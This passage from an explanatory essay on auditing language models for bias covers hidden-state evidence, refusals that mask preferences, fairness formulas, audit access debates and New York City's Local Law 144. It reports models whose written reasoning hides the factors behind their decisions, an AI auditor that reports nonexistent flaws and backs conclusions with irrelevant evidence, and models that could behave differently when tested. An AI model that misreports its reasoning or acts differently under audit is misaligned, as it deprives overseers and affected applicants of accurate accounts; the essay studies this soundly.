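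An auditor who assumed that a stronger representation of race meant more bias would therefore have ranked the aligned and unaligned models in the wrong order. Removing information about race reduced bias in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, while adding it reduced bias here. An auditor can't tell whether a model is biased from the amount of information about race in its hidden states, because the effect depends on what the later layers do with that information.

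The 91.4 percent figure may not measure racial bias, because the colour words are as ambiguous here as in Bai and colleagues' test. Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. When they used names instead of colour words, only 38.5 percent of the aligned model's implicit answers were stereotyped, which suggests the effect may not extend to prompts about identifiable people. They also tested only Llama 3 models and these two ambiguous words.

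### Preferences behind refusals

Counting refusals as fair answers can also hide a model's internal preferences. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that refuse to choose between groups can still have strong preferences between them.

*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports a similar pattern from outputs alone. On decision tasks, models with strong alignment training refused 16.1 percent of prompts on average, but chose the stereotyped option in 98 percent of the cases they answered. Versions of Grok 4.1, which refused far less often, gave stereotyped answers across all the tasks. The paper concludes that alignment training redirects bias rather than removing it. Its evidence fits that conclusion, but it compares models from different companies, which differ in more than the amount of alignment training.

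These preferences matter in practice if they affect how the model responds to some ordinary request that it doesn't refuse. A model that always declines to say which nationality makes the best employee does no harm through that question. But a preference for one nationality could still harm people if it affected how the model ranked their CVs, and an output test could check for that directly.

### Written reasoning as evidence

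Many models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is also an output, and it does not necessarily include everything that affects the decision, though it may look like a record of what happened inside the model.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the bias, which appears as a gap of 10 to 11 percentage points when the decisions are compared.

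In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such omissions. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision, such as religion or formal writing. The system then creates two versions of many applications, one with the factor and one without. It reports a hidden bias if the factor significantly changes decisions and the tested model cites it as a reason in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

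One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt as too serious in one but decided that a good credit record outweighed it in the other. The study's system for detecting bias also found biases that nobody had specified in advance, including one about fluency in Spanish.

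In hiring, all the hidden race and gender biases favoured Black applicants or women, by about 3 to 5 points. This agrees with Karvonen and Marks, but the evidence isn't fully independent because both studies used the same collection of CVs. In many other cases, the models cited the factor as a reason, so written reasoning can still reveal some biases. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions, and some of these effects may be legitimate. For example, an employer with Spanish-speaking customers might want the model to favour Spanish speakers.

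Reasoning can also be biased when the answer isn't. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared bias in the reasoning and answers of five open-weight models on the BBQ questions. The correlation was below 0.6 for every type of bias. They counted any wrong answer as biased, including simple mistakes, which may have weakened the correlation. When they gave the models unbiased reasoning, the answers generally improved, so the reasoning affects the answer but doesn't fully explain it.

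Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, looked at hidden states while models reasoned about gender. Telling a model to think step by step didn't reliably help. It raised the share of questions that Llama 3 8B correctly answered with "unknown" from 43 to 76 percent on BBQ, but lowered QwQ's share from 85 to 68 percent on another benchmark.

The researchers also trained small networks to predict from hidden states whether the model would choose the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or "unknown" answer. The predictions were usually accurate, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Pearman and colleagues conclude that gender bias remains in the hidden states and that the improvements are superficial. This goes further than the evidence allows, because a model computes its answer from its hidden states, and we would expect them to predict that answer whether or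 not it is biased. Changing the hidden states and measuring the effect on the answer would be a better test.

### When a hidden bias could harm someone

A bank's customers can't edit the hidden states of its model. If a biased decision appears only after a researcher adds a vector that no real application could produce, no customer is denied a mortgage because of it. Premise 4 is right about this. For the same reason, Gemma's equal approval rates are better evidence than its steered denials of how the model treats applicants like those in the test.

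But a test covers only a small sample of the inputs a model will receive. First names revealed a bias in Llama that mostly did not appear when sex was stated, and a company description revealed biases in models that had passed a simpler hiring test. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that Gemma's equal treatment was fragile when someone tried to undermine it. A steering result can therefore be a useful reason to run more output tests, even if it can't be used to predict their results.

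Premise 4 also assumes that a model affects people only through its text or decisions. Some systems, such as image search engines, compare a model's internal vectors without generating text. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that when an image doesn't make a person's gender clear, the models it tested represent florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female, yet some or most of them answer "male" when they have to choose. A search engine that used those vectors could favour pictures of women for "nurse", while a chatbot built on the same model called the nurse a man.

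## Which claims about bias need which kind of access

Different claims about bias need different evidence, and only some need access to the model's internals. Suppose an employer runs its hiring tool on 1,500 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and the tool makes the same decision for both CVs in every pair. The employer could claim that the tool treated men and women alike in this test, that it will do so for next year's applicants, or that it will do so for any applicant at all. If the test had found a gap, the employer might also claim to know the cause.

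| Claim | What queries can establish | What internals add | What neither can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system treats these groups differently on these inputs | The whole claim, given enough queries to rule out chance | Possible explanations | Whether the difference is unjust |
| It will not do so on inputs like these | An upper limit on how often it happens | Ideas for which cases to test next | Whether future inputs will resemble the tested ones |
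| It will not do so on any input | That the claim is false, if a counterexample turns up | A better search for counterexamples | At present, that the claim is true of a large language model |
| This is why it does so | Which changes to the input change the decision | Which internal signals the decision depends on | Why the developers built it that way |

### Differences in the cases tested

Queries are enough to show that a system treated two groups differently, because the claim is about its outputs. If the decisions differ, examining the hidden states can't refute the claim.

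The tester still has to rule out chance. Many systems sample their answers, so a decision can change when someone submits the same CV twice. If the decision changes in 5 percent of pairs with different names and also in 5 percent of pairs with the same name, the test has found no effect of the name.

The tester also has to define different treatment. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, write two common definitions of fairness as formulas. Statistical parity requires the average decisions for two groups to be close:

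|average of f over group 1 − average of f over group 2| ≤ η

Here f is the decision (1 for yes, 0 for no) and η is the largest gap the auditor will accept. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar decisions:

D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × d(x, x′) for every pair of inputs x and x′

The function d measures how much two applicants differ, D measures how much the decisions about them differ, and L sets how fast decisions may change as applicants become less alike. If the auditor treats applications that differ only in name as identical, d is 0, so any difference between the decisions breaks the rule.

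A system can pass one test and fail the other. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, Gemma approved the two groups at nearly equal rates, so it would satisfy statistical parity with η set to one percentage point. But it made different decisions within 22 of the 1,500 pairs, which violates individual fairness.

### Inputs like the ones tested

A test without any changed decisions doesn't show that changes never happen. If p is the true share of pairs in which the decision changes, the probability of seeing no changes in 1,500 random pairs is (1 − p)^1500. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper limit:

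p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1500) ≈ 0.002

The employer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the tool changes its decision in no more than about 0.2 percent of such pairs. In a million applications, 0.2 percent is 2,000 people. When no pair shows a change, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs, so 100 pairs would give a limit of 3 percent, and a limit of 0.01 percent would take 30,000 pairs. For Gemma, which did change some decisions, the same kind of calculation gives a range of about 1.0 to 2.2 percent for the true rate.

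The limit applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. It wouldn't hold for applicants from another country, or after the employer added a description of its culture to the prompt, which was enough to produce bias in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment. The test cases must also be drawn independently. An auditor who made 1,500 pairs by putting different names into 15 CVs would know much less about the effect of the CV than one who used 1,500 different CVs.

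Even a correctly drawn sample can easily miss a rare problem. If a phrase that triggers bias appears in one application in 10,000, there is an 86 percent chance that none of the 1,500 pairs contains it.

Internals could strengthen the prediction by showing that the model lacks the information it would need to discriminate. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tell conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. If no classifier could tell from the hidden states which kind of user the model was talking to, that would be better evidence against such pandering than inoffensive answers. This reasoning is harder to apply to hiring, because even a fair model represents applicants' names, which carry information about sex and race. In hiring, white-box access is more useful for choosing what to test next. For example, steering suggested a gender bias in Llama, which tests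 using first names then revealed.

### Any input at all

Statistical parity concerns an average, which an auditor can estimate from a sample. Individual fairness applies to every pair of inputs, so a single pair can violate it, and sampling can't rule out such a pair. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave.

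White-box access allows a better search for counterexamples. Gradients show how a small change to the input would shift the output, so an auditor could use them to look for wording that widens the gap in output between two names. Casper and colleagues report that such searches are more efficient than guessing and find failures people would be unlikely to think of. But the searches often produce text that looks like nonsense, and a tool that discriminates only when a CV contains such text will rarely harm a real applicant.

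Failing to find bias in a model doesn't prove that it has none. A full understanding of the model's computations might prove it, but researchers have reached that understanding only for networks doing simple tasks, and Casper and colleagues call scaling it up an open challenge. So for now, no employer can honestly claim that a large language model will never discriminate.

An employer can get a narrower guarantee by changing the system around the model. If a program deletes the name before the model reads the CV, the name can't affect the decision. The model could still infer race from other details, such as a college's alumni network.

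### Why a system discriminates

An auditor can use queries to show that changing a name changed a decision, and can narrow down the cause by removing the college or the address and checking whether the decision still changes with the name. Queries can't show which computation produced the decision, and the model's own explanation is unreliable.

With white-box access, a researcher can identify internal signals that the model probably uses, as Karvonen and Marks did, but can't determine how the model came to use them. To investigate that, an auditor needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, meaning the training data, documentation, code and results of internal tests. If an unrepresentative group of people rated a model's answers during training, for example, the records might reveal a likely source of bias that nobody could identify from the weights.

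The developers' intentions are also outside the model. Cen and Alur note that blame depends on intent under much of US law. An email in which a manager dismissed a known bias could matter more in court than the model's hidden states.

### The dispute over audits

Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for several reasons. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and their choices reflect what they expect to find. A developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying problem. Auditors also can't tell whether a model is fair or a separate filter is blocking its offensive answers. The difference matters if another company uses the same model without the filter. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives the public and regulators unwarranted confidence.

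Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's architecture without its weights, none of which is enough to identify the model, since developers can train very different models from the same data. Only the trained model provides direct evidence about the system people will use. Black-box tests also reveal little about how a company built its system, and auditors can reuse them when the company changes its architecture.

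Cen and Alur go too far when they say the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. A model might recognize a test and answer more carefully, or the company might change the model afterwards. They do list manipulated audits among the problems for future work.

The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Cen and Alur say that it isn't enough for every audit, and Casper and colleagues don't propose giving up queries. They differ more on how much extra access should be routine. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for more scrutiny. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because an audit procedure used on many systems can't be tailored to each one.

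Filters are also a reason that weights can't replace queries. Customers use the model together with its system prompt and filters, so an auditor who has only the weights would be testing something no customer uses. An auditor should query the product to find out whether it discriminates, but testing whether the model would still be safe without the filter requires access to the unfiltered model.

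### How much an auditor found by queries alone

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well an AI auditor could find known flaws in systems without seeing inside them. The systems were eight small statistical models, not language models. They included logistic regressions and neural networks, and they predicted death or dependency after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient.

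Liu and Yang made 24 flawed copies of a model that predicts patients' risk. In some, they lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup, such as patients over a certain age with a particular symptom. This change would turn a 50 percent risk into 27 percent. In others, they reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden jump in risk. GPT-6 Astra then audited each model three times, using a tool that returned only predictions.

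It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these kinds of flaws found all 24.

The auditor also reported many other problems, and 60 percent of the 1,089 reports that could be checked failed a test that was fixed in advance. Most of the failures described real features that were too small to pass, but 15 percent of all checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model. The auditor listed an average of 17.3 problems per run on the clean models and 10.0 on the flawed ones. A company that received such a list would need to check each item with further queries.

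Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two neural networks, but this barely improved its descriptions of them. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this part of the experiment couldn't show whether weights make flaws easier to find.

These results show that queries can reveal large flaws in a system with few inputs. The subgroups contained 6 to 13 percent of patients, so even 100 random patients would almost certainly include someone affected. The tool also returned exact risk estimates instead of a yes or no, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. An auditor of a hiring chatbot that accepts any text would have none of these advantages.

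### Internal evidence in audit reports

More access produces better audits only if auditors interpret what they see correctly. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, using a language model as the auditor. The model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. Along with the passage, it received different packages of evidence, such as key sentences from the text or readings from inside another model, Gemma 2 2B, taken while Gemma processed the passage. Reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5.

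| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentences from the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal readings from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal readings alone made the reports less useful and less closely tied to the text. Combining them with key sentences gave the most useful reports, but that package was seven times as large as the one with key sentences alone, so the improvement may be due to its size rather than the combination.

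The most worrying result came from the 60 reports based on readings from the wrong passage. Of these, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. In those 39, the auditor had understood the passage but supported its conclusions with irrelevant data, and only three warned that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right would have missed the problem.

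The experiment can't show whether internals help auditors find bias, because the task was to interpret a text, and Gemma's hidden states have little to do with what a law means. But it suggests a safeguard for bias audits. An auditor could also give the same analyst internal readings from an unrelated model, and distrust the method if the analyst reported findings just as confidently.

### Access without handing over the weights

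Companies often object that white-box audits could leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce that risk.

An auditor could send code for the company to run on its own servers and get back only the results, such as a WEAT score. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access if the auditor can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. The company could also provide a mock version of the model for the auditor to use while developing the code.

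The company would still have to check what it returned, since some internal values would let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process in which companies can object to particular requests and someone settles the dispute. The auditor also has to trust that the company ran the code on the right model, but could partly check this by sending the same prompts to the public product and comparing the answers.

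Auditors could instead work at a secure site run by the developer, where they could examine the model freely without taking it away. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends inspectors to nuclear facilities, and has more than 300 of them from about 80 countries. On-site work is more flexible than sending code, but it costs more and requires auditors to travel.

Legal duties can support either arrangement. In finance, contracts bind auditors to confidentiality, and US law restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues note that AI companies already trust their employees with secrets, even though competitors regularly try to recruit them.

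The law may also have to require companies to give auditors access. An audit can expose a company to embarrassment or lawsuits, so companies have good reason to offer as little access as possible. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every external audit of a leading system they knew of had been black-box.

### What New York City's law measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), one of the first laws to require bias audits of hiring software, bases those audits only on outcomes. Employers can't use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection still lists the requirement on its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

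The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest such share to get the group's impact ratio. In the city's example, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 percent), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Auditors must calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these. As a rule of thumb, US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but the city sets no minimum.

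An impact ratio doesn't show how a tool would treat two people with the same CV. A low ratio could reflect differences in qualifications, and a ratio of 1 could hide unequal treatment if the group the tool treated worse had stronger applicants. Matched pairs would separate these possibilities, but the law normally requires historical data from the tool's use. DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says auditors may use test data only when there is too little historical data.

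Small groups can also make the ratio unstable. The lowest ratio in the city's example is 0.79, for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, and this group is below that threshold.

When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do so, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio would be 1.00, which indicates parity, even if the employer interviewed only the top ten.

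Missing data can change the result too. Auditors can't guess an applicant's race or sex, so they have to leave out people who didn't state it. The city's example leaves out 250 applicants. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would drop from 0.84 to below 0.8.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found this problem in practice. They collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months and concluded that many tools could be breaking the 0.8 rule once missing data was considered. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole or most heavily weighted factor in a decision, or can overrule other factors.

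Enforcement has also been weak. The state comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects DCWP to become more aggressive in general. The City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

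### Who has to prove what

Local Law 144 doesn't specify whether an auditor should presume that a tool is fair. Cen and Alur show that this choice can decide the result. Suppose a different law allowed a hiring tool to change its decision in at most 1 percent of matched pairs, and an auditor found no changes in 100 pairs. An auditor required to presume the tool fair would pass it, because there is no evidence against it, but one required to presume it unfair would fail it, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent. The company would need at least 299 pairs without a change to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 1 percent.

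Companies therefore have a reason to share more data if auditors presume that a tool is unfair, and as little as they can if auditors presume that it is fair. New York's rules allow test data when there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but DCWP hasn't defined the term. Significance normally means strong evidence against the starting assumption, so if auditors assume that a tool is fair and it is, collecting more data won't normally produce a significant result.

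Auditors can calculate every figure that New York requires without access to a model's internals. They may not need to query the model either, since the employer's records can be enough. The law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly in the audit, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

The EU AI Act takes a broader approach, at least as Cen and Alur described it in 2024. Providers must assess high-risk systems before release and after any substantial change, against requirements on safety, transparency, human oversight and data. These requirements cover how a company builds and supervises a system as well as what the system does. In their summary, Cen and Alur mention no set measure of outcomes, like the impact ratio, and no duty to let auditors read hidden states. The summary relies on figures from before the Act was final, so it is a guide to the Act's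 general approach and not to the duties now in force.
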